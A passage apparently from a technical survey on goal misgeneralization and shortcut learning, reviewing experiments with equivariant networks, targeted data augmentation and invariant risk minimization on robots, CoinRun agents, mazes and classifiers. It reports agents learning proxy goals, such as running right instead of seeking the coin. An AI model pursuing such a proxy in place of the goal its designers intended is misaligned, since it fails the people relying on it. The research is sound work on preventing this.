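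Wang and colleagues then experimented with simulated robot arms. The robot receives a depth image centred on its gripper and chooses how far to open the gripper, where to move it, and how much to turn it. When the scene rotates, the horizontal movement must rotate too, while the other commands stay the same. The robot receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

The robot learned to pull two blocks together, pick up objects and open a drawer when its networks had symmetry under 45-degree rotations built in. Every method started from 20 demonstrations and received four randomly rotated copies of each new step of experience. Still, none of the four alternatives learned to pick up objects or open the drawer, and only one learned to pull the blocks together. Each result averages four runs. The comparison shows that the built-in symmetry greatly reduced the data needed, but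 the objects had random positions and orientations in both training and testing, so this experiment also did not test whether the robot would learn a proxy goal.

*Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the design to robots that receive their goal as an input. One network encodes the state and action, another encodes the goal, and the critic scores how well the two encodings match. The score stays the same when the state, action and goal all rotate together. This seems closer to the problem of wrong goals, but the symmetry does not determine which features must match. If the target object always had the same colour as its surroundings in training, a critic that compared only colours would also give the same score after rotation.

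### One orientation in training, every orientation in testing

Wang and colleagues tested whether equivariant networks can handle transformed tasks, which is a separate question from whether they learn faster. They fixed the orientation of the objects during training and randomized it afterwards. They trained without rotated copies of the data, so that any generalization to new orientations had to come from the architecture. Only the equivariant robot succeeded at random orientations.

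Wang and colleagues do not discuss a possible proxy in this setup. If the second block always lies in the same direction from the first, "pull the block that way" earns the same reward as "pull the blocks together". Rotation symmetry rules out the fixed direction. However, the results show only how much reward each robot earned. An ordinary robot would have earned nothing whether it pursued the wrong goal, by skilfully pulling the block in the old direction, or lost its skill and fumbled the grasp.

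A study from June 2026, *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, examines the same kind of transfer in more detail. It trains world models, which predict what will happen after an action, on a narrow wedge of orientations. It then rotates the test data through the rest of the group. The error score is the squared prediction error divided by the error of predicting no change, so a score of 1 means the model is useless. The table gives single runs:

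| Task | Equivariant model, any orientation | Ordinary model, training orientations | Ordinary model, worst new orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block), direct measurements | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| PushT, learned representation | 0.26 | 1.14 | 15.7 |
| Three-dimensional point clouds | 0.23 | 0.31 | 5.3 |

Over five runs of each of the last two tasks, the ordinary model's error grew by median factors of 12.7 and 17.2, respectively. The PushT figure deserves less weight, because the ordinary model was useless even on familiar orientations when it used a learned representation. On 1,240 recorded movements of real robot arms, both models were accurate at the original orientations, with errors of 0.003 and 0.004. Under random rotations, the ordinary model's error grew about elevenfold, while the equivariant model's did not change.

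A short proof shows that the equivariant model's error must be constant. Rotating the situation and the action rotates both the prediction and the true outcome, so the difference between them also rotates and its length stays the same. The study therefore treats the constant error as a check that the code is correct and the ordinary model's failure as the finding.

The study also shows that a model's error can be the same at every orientation without being low. With 512 training examples, the equivariant model's error on point clouds was 0.43 at every orientation. When objects exerted forces on each other, the ordinary model was more accurate in the training wedge, with an error of 0.07 against 0.30. The equivariant layers could not represent the products of vectors needed to compute those forces, so the architecture excluded functions that the symmetry allows. The ordinary model's error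 still grew by a median factor of 11.7 at new orientations.

When the model guided a planner, the exact guarantee held only if the planner shared the model's symmetry. On 48 block-turning tasks with a symmetric planner, rotating the task did not measurably change the equivariant system's final angle, while the ordinary system's error rose by 3.7 degrees on average. With a planner whose movement limits formed a square, the equivariant system's results on individual tasks shifted by up to 34 degrees, although the average change was indistinguishable from zero. The dense layers in the CoinRun agent broke the exact guarantee in the same way.

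In the June study, the planner received the target as an input. The system had to learn how the world moves but not what to aim for, so there was no opportunity for it to learn a proxy goal.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have trained an equivariant agent where a proxy goal earns full reward and then tested it where the proxy and intended goals differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list other proposed remedies for goal misgeneralization, such as describing the task in words or letting the agent ask an expert, but they do not include equivariant networks.

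Their corner maze would suit such a test. A researcher could give the mouse a network with all eight symmetries of the square, train it with the cheese in the top-left corner, and then test it with the cheese in each of the 169 positions. Success in the four corners would only confirm the theory. Results from the other 165 positions would show whether the mouse had learned to seek the cheese or to visit the corner nearest to it. The dish maze would serve as a control, because the same symmetries do not distinguish the dish from the cheese.

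### When the built-in symmetry is wrong

All the robot experiments used tasks that have the symmetry built into the network. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* calls a symmetry correct if transformed inputs occur in the data and need the transformed answer, incorrect if they occur but need a different answer, and extrinsic if they don't occur. By this classification, rotation was extrinsic while Wang and colleagues trained their robot at one orientation, because the data contained no rotated scenes. It became correct when they tested the robot at the other orientations.

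If a symmetry is incorrect, an invariant classifier does best by giving each orbit its most common label. Its smallest possible error rate is then

Σ over orbits of [P(orbit) − max over labels y of P(orbit, y)]

Suppose every handwritten 9 were exactly an upside-down 6, and each digit made up a tenth of the data. A classifier that is invariant to half-turns would then get at least 10% of all images wrong.

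Robots easily meet milder versions of this problem. Wang and colleagues point out that a camera not pointed straight down, or a visible robot arm, breaks the image's rotation symmetry even if the task is symmetric. They also note that some Atari games lack the required symmetry in their rewards or dynamics. In the June 2026 study, the equivariant model's error at new orientations rose when the simulated world was made less symmetric, but it stayed below the ordinary model's even when the world was more than halfway to asymmetry. An approximately correct symmetry can therefore still help with prediction. The symmetry may need to be much more accurate for a goal, since a mouse that should return to one particular corner gains nothing from treating all four alike.

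### Whether large models catch up

If large models learn symmetries from data, building them in may be unnecessary. Gruver and colleagues compared hundreds of trained image classifiers and found that larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) also found that equivariance to shifts correlates with accuracy, but that reducing a model's capacity increases it, as do data augmentation and convolutions. Gruver and colleagues compared existing models that differed in many ways at once, so size alone may not explain the trend they found.

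More data narrows the gap in accuracy. With 50 training images per class, Kayhan and van Gemert's border correction raised a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, from 26.4% to 31.1%. With the full dataset, the correction made little difference.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) compared equivariant and ordinary transformers that predict how rigid bodies collide. The equivariant models needed less data, but ordinary models trained with data augmentation caught up after enough passes through the data. At every computing budget tested, the equivariant models were still more accurate. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, does not have the built-in rotation symmetry of its predecessor's structure module and was trained on randomly rotated structures instead.

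The June 2026 study found that augmentation over the whole group cut the ordinary model's error at new orientations to 1.06 to 1.46 times its error at familiar ones. When the models guided a planner, the augmented model's error was still 7% higher at new orientations, while the equivariant model's error did not increase, but this difference is small for most practical purposes.

All of this evidence concerns accuracy. Augmented models catch up because a designer chose the transformation and applied it to the data, which requires the same knowledge as building it in. Scale without augmentation is a weaker substitute for built-in symmetry when the concern is which goal a model learns. Gruver and colleagues' measure covers very small shifts and rotations, and no series of these turns a picture into its mirror image. In CoinRun, mirror symmetry rules out "always move right", but an agent trained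 only on levels that run from left to right has no mirrored levels from which to learn that symmetry, however large its network is.

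## Experiments with data augmentation

Data augmentation can use transformations that do not form a symmetry group, including ones that cannot be undone. Cropping a photograph discards pixels, and pasting a bird onto a new background replaces part of the picture, but both produce usable training examples. Augmentation can therefore make changes that would be hard to build into an architecture, including some that separate a proxy from the true goal.

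Generic augmentation applies standard changes such as crops, flips and small colour shifts, usually to raise average accuracy. Targeted augmentation alters one feature that the designer suspects the model uses as a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph. Most of the experiments below test which features an image classifier relies on to predict a label, and only the maze with coloured objects tests a goal.

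### Changes that leave the shortcut in place

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) state in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that augmentation may not make a model robust to a shortcut unless some of the transformations disrupt that shortcut. They tested this with gulls and warblers pasted onto photographs of water or land. In training, 90% of the pictures with water showed a gull and 90% of those with land showed a warbler, and the test sets varied these shares. A network trained with random flips and rotations did worse than their own method, which performed best when the test backgrounds differed greatly from the training pattern.

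The exclusion criterion predicts this failure. Flipping an image flips the gull and the water together, so the augmented copies still show gulls on water. Only a change that puts gulls on land would make the background less predictive of the label.

Makar and colleagues' method uses a label for each picture's background instead of altering the pictures. It gives each example the weight P(bird)P(background)/P(bird, background). If the birds and the backgrounds are each split evenly, a gull on water gets 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 and a gull on land gets 0.25/0.05 = 5, so the two backgrounds count equally for each bird. A penalty also discourages the network from encoding the background. On chest X-rays where a patient's sex predicted pneumonia in training but not in testing, the model had a 0.75 chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one, against 0.62 with ordinary training.

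Reweighting works only if the training data includes at least a few gulls on land. The original CoinRun levels contain no such exceptions, so there is nothing to reweight, but targeted augmentation can create examples of the missing combination. Both methods require the designer to identify the shortcut in advance, which Makar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method.

### Making a shortcut harder to learn

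A transformation can also help without breaking the link between the shortcut and the label. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, added a row of random pixels to small pictures of cats and dogs. In one version, the row was in the upper half of the cat pictures and the lower half of the dog pictures, so its height identified the class. They then moved only this row, by up to two pixels at random in each pass through the data. After the standard trimming of the borders, the row ranged over positions 5 to 9 in cat pictures and 18 to 22 in dog pictures. Height still separated the classes perfectly in pictures with the row, but accuracy improved on test pictures without it. Random crops, which move the whole picture, could raise that accuracy further.

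The paper's explanation concerns the order in which a network learns. Gradient descent can fit a training example by learning a feature that indicates the label or by memorizing noise in that example. In the paper's simplified two-layer network, ignoring constants, the network learns the feature before it memorizes the noise only if the share of examples containing the feature exceeds σ^q/n, where n is the number of examples, σ measures the noise, and q depends on the network's activation function.

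Suppose n is 1,000 and σ^q is 100, so the threshold for learning a view is 10% of the data. If one view of an animal makes up 55% of the data and nine others make up 5% each, the network learns the common view and memorizes the rest. An augmentation that turns each view into all the others produces 10,000 examples, with 10% showing each view. The threshold falls to 1%, so the network learns all ten. Shen and colleagues prove this for noise but only sketch the extension to spurious features, whose influence depends on how much more often they occur in one class than in the other.

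The cat-and-dog test removed the planted row and included no pictures in which the row and the animal indicated different labels. Higher accuracy therefore shows that the network had learned more about cats and dogs, but it could still have followed the row if a cat picture had contained one in the lower half. Similarly, an agent may recognize cheese when no dish is in sight and still go to the dish when it sees both.

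### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues ran a maze experiment to see whether an agent had learned to pursue a color or a shape. In training, they rewarded the agent for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. In the test mazes, they replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the only way to the gem led through the line. The training reward would be the same whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, but this behavior is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines.

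Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) followed this up in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million episodes. They first found that the original comparison was flawed, because shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, where an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other.

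Most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents chose it, but others still chose the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

The way a computer stores colour explains much of this. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the green grid also detects a green line and a yellow gem, but a pure red line on a black background does not appear in that grid. On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

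Some agents did not fit any pattern. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer could train a few agents, find that they all sought lines, and still deploy another that did not.

An obvious remedy is to use targeted augmentation to recolour the line at random during training while keeping the reward. An agent that looks for yellow, or for anything bright in the green grid, then loses reward whenever the line is red. But the designer could instead keep the colour and vary the shape, so that the reward lies on yellow lines, yellow gems and yellow squares. Both schemes are consistent with every level in the original training set, yet recolouring teaches the agent to seek lines, while varying the shape teaches it to seek yellow objects. Recolouring favours lines only because the designer has decided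 that colour does not matter, and that decision adds information that was not in the original reward.

Recolouring also doesn't rule out a third goal, "go to whatever object is there". Each training maze contains a single target object, so an agent with this goal earns full reward whatever the object's colour. If it met a red line and a yellow gem together, it might pick either. To rule out this goal, the designer would have to add gems that earn nothing, which again means specifying what the goal is.

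### Augmenting what an agent sees

A classifier's label stays valid as long as the edit does not change what the picture shows. An agent's picture must also match the effects of its actions and the reward that follows. Recolouring the line in every frame preserves this match because colour affects neither movement nor reward. If the designer only paints CoinRun's coin in a new place, the game still gives the reward at the old place, and the agent would learn to ignore the painted coin. The designer has to move the coin in the level itself. For a proxy tied to a place, targeted augmentation therefore amounts to making levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, as Langosco and colleagues did when they randomized the coin's position.

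Generic augmentation of CoinRun frames does much less to prevent goal misgeneralization, because crops, small shifts and changes of tint all leave the coin beside the end wall. Blanking out random patches of the frame could even favour the proxy of running right. When a patch hides the coin, an agent that runs right still earns its reward, while an agent that steers by the coin can't see its target.

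Such changes may still help an agent cope with unfamiliar scenery and obstacles. But to find out whether augmentation had changed the agent's goal, a researcher would have to test it with the coin somewhere else. The coin is always at the far end of CoinRun's standard levels, so a higher score there would not show which goal the agent had learned.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

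A model can rely on several shortcuts at once, as the CoinRun agent did. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and an object beside the car each match the type of car 95% of the time, so a sedan usually stands in an alley near a fire hydrant. The table shows accuracy when the cues match as often as in training, and how many percentage points accuracy drops when one or both cues don't match the car.

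| Training method | Accuracy | Drop, misleading background | Drop, misleading object | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Mixup (generic; blends two images) | 98.3% | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| AugMix (generic; combines several distortions) | 98.2% | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
| CutMix (generic; pastes in part of another image) | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
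| CF+F (targeted) | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble (targeted at both cues) | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix more than halved the performance drop from a misleading object but tripled the drop from a misleading background. The targeted method CF+F removed the object shortcut and barely increased the background drop, from 15.3 points to 16.0. Methods that rebalance the training data by one cue alone had far worse side effects. When Li and colleagues balanced the data by object, the background drop rose from 15.4 points to 60.2.

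"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" proposes Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer on each type of augmentation and another classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets for each image. The method handled both shortcuts, but it only works if the number and types of shortcuts are known in advance.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted: many pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Stamping a similar watermark on the test pictures cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Repainting the training pictures in other styles reduced the network's reliance on texture, but the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 percentage points. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so six points is a difference of three pictures. The effects on UrbanCars were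 much larger.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model in which each cue adds a weighted vote. A cue that agrees with the label with probability u has weight ln(u/(1 − u)). The model classifies an example correctly if the weight of the real feature, plus the weights of the shortcuts that agree with the label, exceeds the total weight of the shortcuts that disagree. Augmentation that randomizes a shortcut sets its weight to zero.

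Suppose the real feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, the background 85% and the object 90%. Their weights are about 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2. The table gives the total vote for the correct label when the real feature is intact, and a negative total means an error.

| Misleading cue | Nothing randomized | Background randomized | Both randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 1.4 + 1.7 − 2.2 = 0.9 | 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8 | 1.4 |
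| Background only | 1.4 − 1.7 + 2.2 = 1.9 | 1.4 + 2.2 = 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Both | 1.4 − 1.7 − 2.2 = −2.5 | 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8 | 1.4 |

When only the object is misleading, randomizing the background turns a correct answer into an error, because the background had helped outweigh the object. The worst total still improves, from −2.5 to −0.8. Alavi proves that, in the model, randomizing one more shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group of examples, although it can lower accuracy on others. The designer also does not have to find every shortcut, as long as the real feature outweighs all the remaining ones combined.

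The same pattern appeared with photographs of birds that had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomly replacing the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.5% with neither randomized, 93.4% with only the background randomized, and 98.2% with both randomized.

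Protecting a model against some shortcuts did not protect it against others. In a test with eight planted shortcuts, randomizing four of them cut accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the related criticism that the usual evaluations check whether a model avoids known shortcuts but not whether it uses features relevant to the task.

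For an agent, the worst group corresponds to levels where every remaining proxy leads away from the true goal. Alavi's result suggests that removing one proxy is worthwhile even if the agent then relies more on another. It also means that a test built around the removed proxy can give good results while the agent does worse on untested levels. However, the theorem covers linear classifiers, and an agent's goals need not combine additively.

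### Edits that change the right answer

Targeted augmentation assumes that an edit leaves the correct answer alone. Alavi studies what happens when an automatic checker wrongly accepts an edit that changed the bird itself while the old label stayed in place. In the linear model, the share of such errors has to stay below

δ\* = (p − q)/(2p − 1)

where p is how often the real feature agrees with the label and, if a single shortcut remains, q is how often that shortcut does. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.90 the limit is about 5.6%. Once no shortcut remains, q becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

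If every cue is perfect in the training data, a single bad edit can make a model rely on a shortcut, because the real feature is then wrong on that example while the unedited shortcut still fits all of them. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, though penalizing large weights restored some tolerance to bad edits. Deep networks declined more gradually. When only the background was randomized in the bird photographs, a 5% rate of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

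The same danger applies to the coloured line. If the designer wanted yellow objects, every recoloured level would be a bad edit, and the agent would learn to seek lines because it was rewarded for doing so.

Some edits do no harm but don't help either. On Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, Alavi's procedure reached 93.5% accuracy on the worst group when it could choose from exact, ready-made edits, but only 80.0% with edits from an image generator. Ordinary training reached 74.1%. Across the datasets, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the checker had changed the kind of background.

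Text data can be augmented with counterfactual edits, which change part of a passage so that a model can learn which parts matter. Alavi cites earlier studies in which training on such data was ineffective or harmful. In Alavi's own test, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Training on 12 families of edits raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7% on a challenge set designed to defeat common shortcuts. Selecting particular families worked no better than using all of them.

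Generic augmentation can also change the right answer, and does so more often for some classes than others. A tiny crop, for example, may show enough of one object to identify it but too little of another. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained a network on ImageNet with random crops that kept as little as 8% of a picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%, and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. They also prove that if a transformation changes the true answer while the label stays the same, a model that fits all the augmented data must be biased.

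Exempting the harmed classes from cropping did not help, because cropping the other classes was enough to bias the network. The share of classes harmed varies by network. Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that cropping helps each class. At 95% confidence, they rejected it for 4.5% of classes with the original network, 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with a newer convolutional design. They also tested weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that uses no transformations, and rejected the hypothesis that it helps for 30.3% of classes with the original network, so uneven effects are not unique to augmentation.

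Part of the apparent harm comes from the labels. *Understanding the Class-Specific Effects of Data Augmentations* (Kirichenko, Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) found that most affected classes are ambiguous, often appear together in one picture, or differ only in fine detail. The losses were much less severe with annotations that allow several correct labels per picture. The fuller study, *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, still puts the reported losses for individual classes at up to 20%. These are losses of accuracy, but an agent's average reward could hide a similar problem if augmentation blurred the difference between a rare object it should seek and a common one it should leave alone.

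## Tests of invariant risk minimization on classification tasks

In theory, IRM discards a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label changes enough between training environments. Researchers have mostly tested this by training classifiers on data with a shortcut, then measuring their accuracy, rather than their goals, on data where the shortcut weakens or reverses.

### Colored MNIST

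*Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced the standard test, Colored MNIST, which adds a color shortcut to pictures of handwritten digits:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25% of labels are then flipped, so a digit's shape predicts its label at most 75% of the time.
3. Each picture is colored red for label 1 or green for label 0, but with some exceptions. Color disagrees with the label in 20% of pictures in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

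The scores are averages over ten runs:

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

A model that used only color would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, so ERM was relying on color. IRM scored 17 points lower than ERM in training and 50 points higher in the test. The grayscale model did better than IRM, but making it required knowing that color was the shortcut, while IRM required only a record of which environment each picture came from.

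Colored MNIST suits IRM unusually well because the shortcut predicts the label better than the real feature does, varies in reliability between the training environments, and reverses in the test. A small change to the design can remove IRM's advantage. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used two colors for each label and divided the data in two ways. One division had four environments, each with a single color per label. The other had two environments that mixed each label's colors in the ratios 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM with either division, while a grayscale model worked perfectly. The theory predicts this failure if the two labels shared no colors, because the environments would then have changed how often each color appeared but not which label it indicated.

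### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared IRM, ERM and seven other methods under equal conditions. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained each method on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested it on the one left out. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and IRM's penalty weight λ. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

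The experimenter then has to choose among the 20 resulting models. The usual method is to check them on data like the test data, which isn't available when the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing, one of which uses data from the test domain. They include that rule only for reference and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

| Rule for choosing the model | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
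|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy on each training domain when it is left out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy on data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

None of the other eight methods beat the average accuracy of empirical risk minimization by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization had a clear advantage only when models were selected using test data.

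The 52% in the first row is about what a model would score if it used color whenever color helped in training. DomainBed uses each of the three Colored MNIST environments as the test in turn. When the reversed environment is the test, a model that follows color scores about 10%. When either of the other two is the test, the reversed environment is part of the training data, so color agrees with the label in only 45% to 50% of training pictures. The model then has to use shape and scores about 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, so IRM's score of 51.8% suggests that it relied on color as much as ERM did.

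This happens because the selection rule uses held-out data from the two ordinary training environments, where color predicts the label better than shape. A model that uses color scores higher on these data, so any λ strong enough to remove the shortcut looks worse and is rejected. Leaving out one training domain also fails, but because Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so IRM is left with a single environment and can't make comparisons across environments.

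Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. The same problem would arise with an agent. If a proxy goal earns full reward in training, a designer can't use training reward to identify the value of λ that removes it.

ERM also performed better than earlier papers had suggested. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version scored 85.7% on PACS, against 84.5% for the best published method, and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. They attribute this to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, and they note that the competing methods might improve with the same changes.

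Tests on shifts that occur naturally in real data gave a similar result. Koh and colleagues included IRM in WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of such shifts in both text and images. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues summarize the WILDS results in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, writing that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

### Shortcuts in language inference

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested invariant risk minimization first on artificial data and then, in steps, on more natural data. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Standard datasets for this task contain shortcuts. For example, a hypothesis with a negation word often contradicts its premise, so a model can guess the answer without reading the premise.

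The first task was artificial and used strings of letters, with an added letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In a test where the added letter always disagreed with the label, ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

They then added a marker to each hypothesis in SNLI, a dataset of about half a million sentence pairs, and trained BERT, a pretrained language model. The marker indicated the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The table compares both methods with a model trained on the sentences without markers.

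| Training | Marker right 80% of the time | Marker right 33% of the time | Marker always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no markers in training | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

When the marker was always wrong, ERM scored about 10 points lower than the model trained without markers, and IRM recovered about 4 of those. IRM could not gain much because ERM had not relied heavily on the marker. Dranker and colleagues point out that the sentences alone allow about 90% accuracy, while the marker alone allows about 80%.

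For natural shortcuts, they had to construct the environments from existing examples. They trained a model that saw only the shortcut, such as the hypothesis without its premise, and used its predictions to divide the data into examples where the shortcut gave the right answer, the wrong answer, or no clear answer. They then sampled from these groups in different proportions to set the shortcut's reliability in each environment. IRM beat ERM only slightly on out-of-distribution data, and its results varied a lot between random seeds. It tended to do better when the shortcut was common and strong and the training set was large. When any of these conditions was missing, IRM was less stable and ERM did better.

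MNLI, another language inference dataset, comes divided into genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues found limited benefits when they used the genres as environments, and better results when they built environments that differed in a known bias. A possible reason is that, although genres differ in vocabulary and style, a negation word may signal contradiction about equally often in all of them.

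### Environments designed to expose a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues report the strongest results for IRM on text. They tested three ways a shortcut can arise. In the first, the label determines an extra word inserted throughout the text. In the second, a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. In the third, the shortcut comes from which examples are included, for instance mostly long descriptions of romance films and short ones of thrillers. They tested each on three tasks: judging whether a book review was helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling romances from thrillers.

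The inserted word or selected feature matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. For the hidden variable, the inserted word failed to track the variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other. All the shortcuts reversed in the test. The table shows test accuracy with ERM, then with IRM:

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
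|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines a word | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. But on data like the training data, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

The model's design probably helped IRM. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turned each text into 768 numbers, and training changed only a linear layer that predicted the label from those numbers. A layer this small cannot memorize 70,000 or more examples with noisy labels, so it can't make IRM's penalty vanish by fitting them all, as a large network can. Grunenwald and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the objective, and note that IRM may behave differently when the whole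 language model is trained.

They also chose λ by accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which resembles the rule that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider invalid for benchmarking. The choice hardly mattered in the inserted-word tests on book reviews, where every value they tried gave IRM a large advantage. But in the search for λ, which averaged over two shortcut strengths, ERM beat IRM on all three hidden-variable tasks, at every value of λ and every level of label noise. This conflicts with the paper's statement that all the IRM versions consistently beat ERM, and it suggests that IRM's gains in the middle row of the table depend on the exact setup.

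Label noise also affects how much ERM relies on a shortcut. When Grunenwald and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels in the book reviews from 0% to 25%, ERM's accuracy with the inserted word reversed fell from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. On news articles with no added label noise, however, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3% at the value of λ used in the main tests. Without the added noise, the articles' real content was informative enough that ERM relied less on the inserted word.

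Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap in the shortcut's reliability between the two environments, while keeping its average at 85%. A gap of 20 points, for example, meant 75% in one environment and 95% in the other. Even a small gap was often enough for IRM to begin discarding the shortcut, and larger gaps tended to help more. With no gap, the environments had the same distribution and IRM offered no benefit over ERM.

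### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments in the same paper used shortcuts that already had meaning. One used about 400,000 short biographies, where a person's gender partly predicts their profession. Grunenwald and colleagues formed ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and sampled two environments. People had the more common gender for their profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. In the test, everyone had the less common gender for their profession. Mean accuracy was 43.35% with ERM and 78.78% with IRM.

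IRM helped most when the professions were similar, because the text then contained fewer clues besides gender. For the five most similar pairs, average accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3%, and for the five least similar it rose from 58.4% to 85.3%. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is worse than guessing. The shortcut occurs naturally, but Grunenwald and colleagues controlled its strength by setting how often gender matched the profession and flipping 25% of the training labels. They did this because each profession's vocabulary was otherwise too informative for the model to rely on gender.

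The other experiment added actors' names to film reviews. In training, 5% of reviews received a name, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The name matched the review's sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

| Method | No name added | Name matches the sentiment | Name is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
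| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

A strong penalty made the model depend less on the names but reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews by about 4 points. With λ = 10, accuracy over the three conditions was slightly higher than ERM's (74.5% against 73.9%), but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

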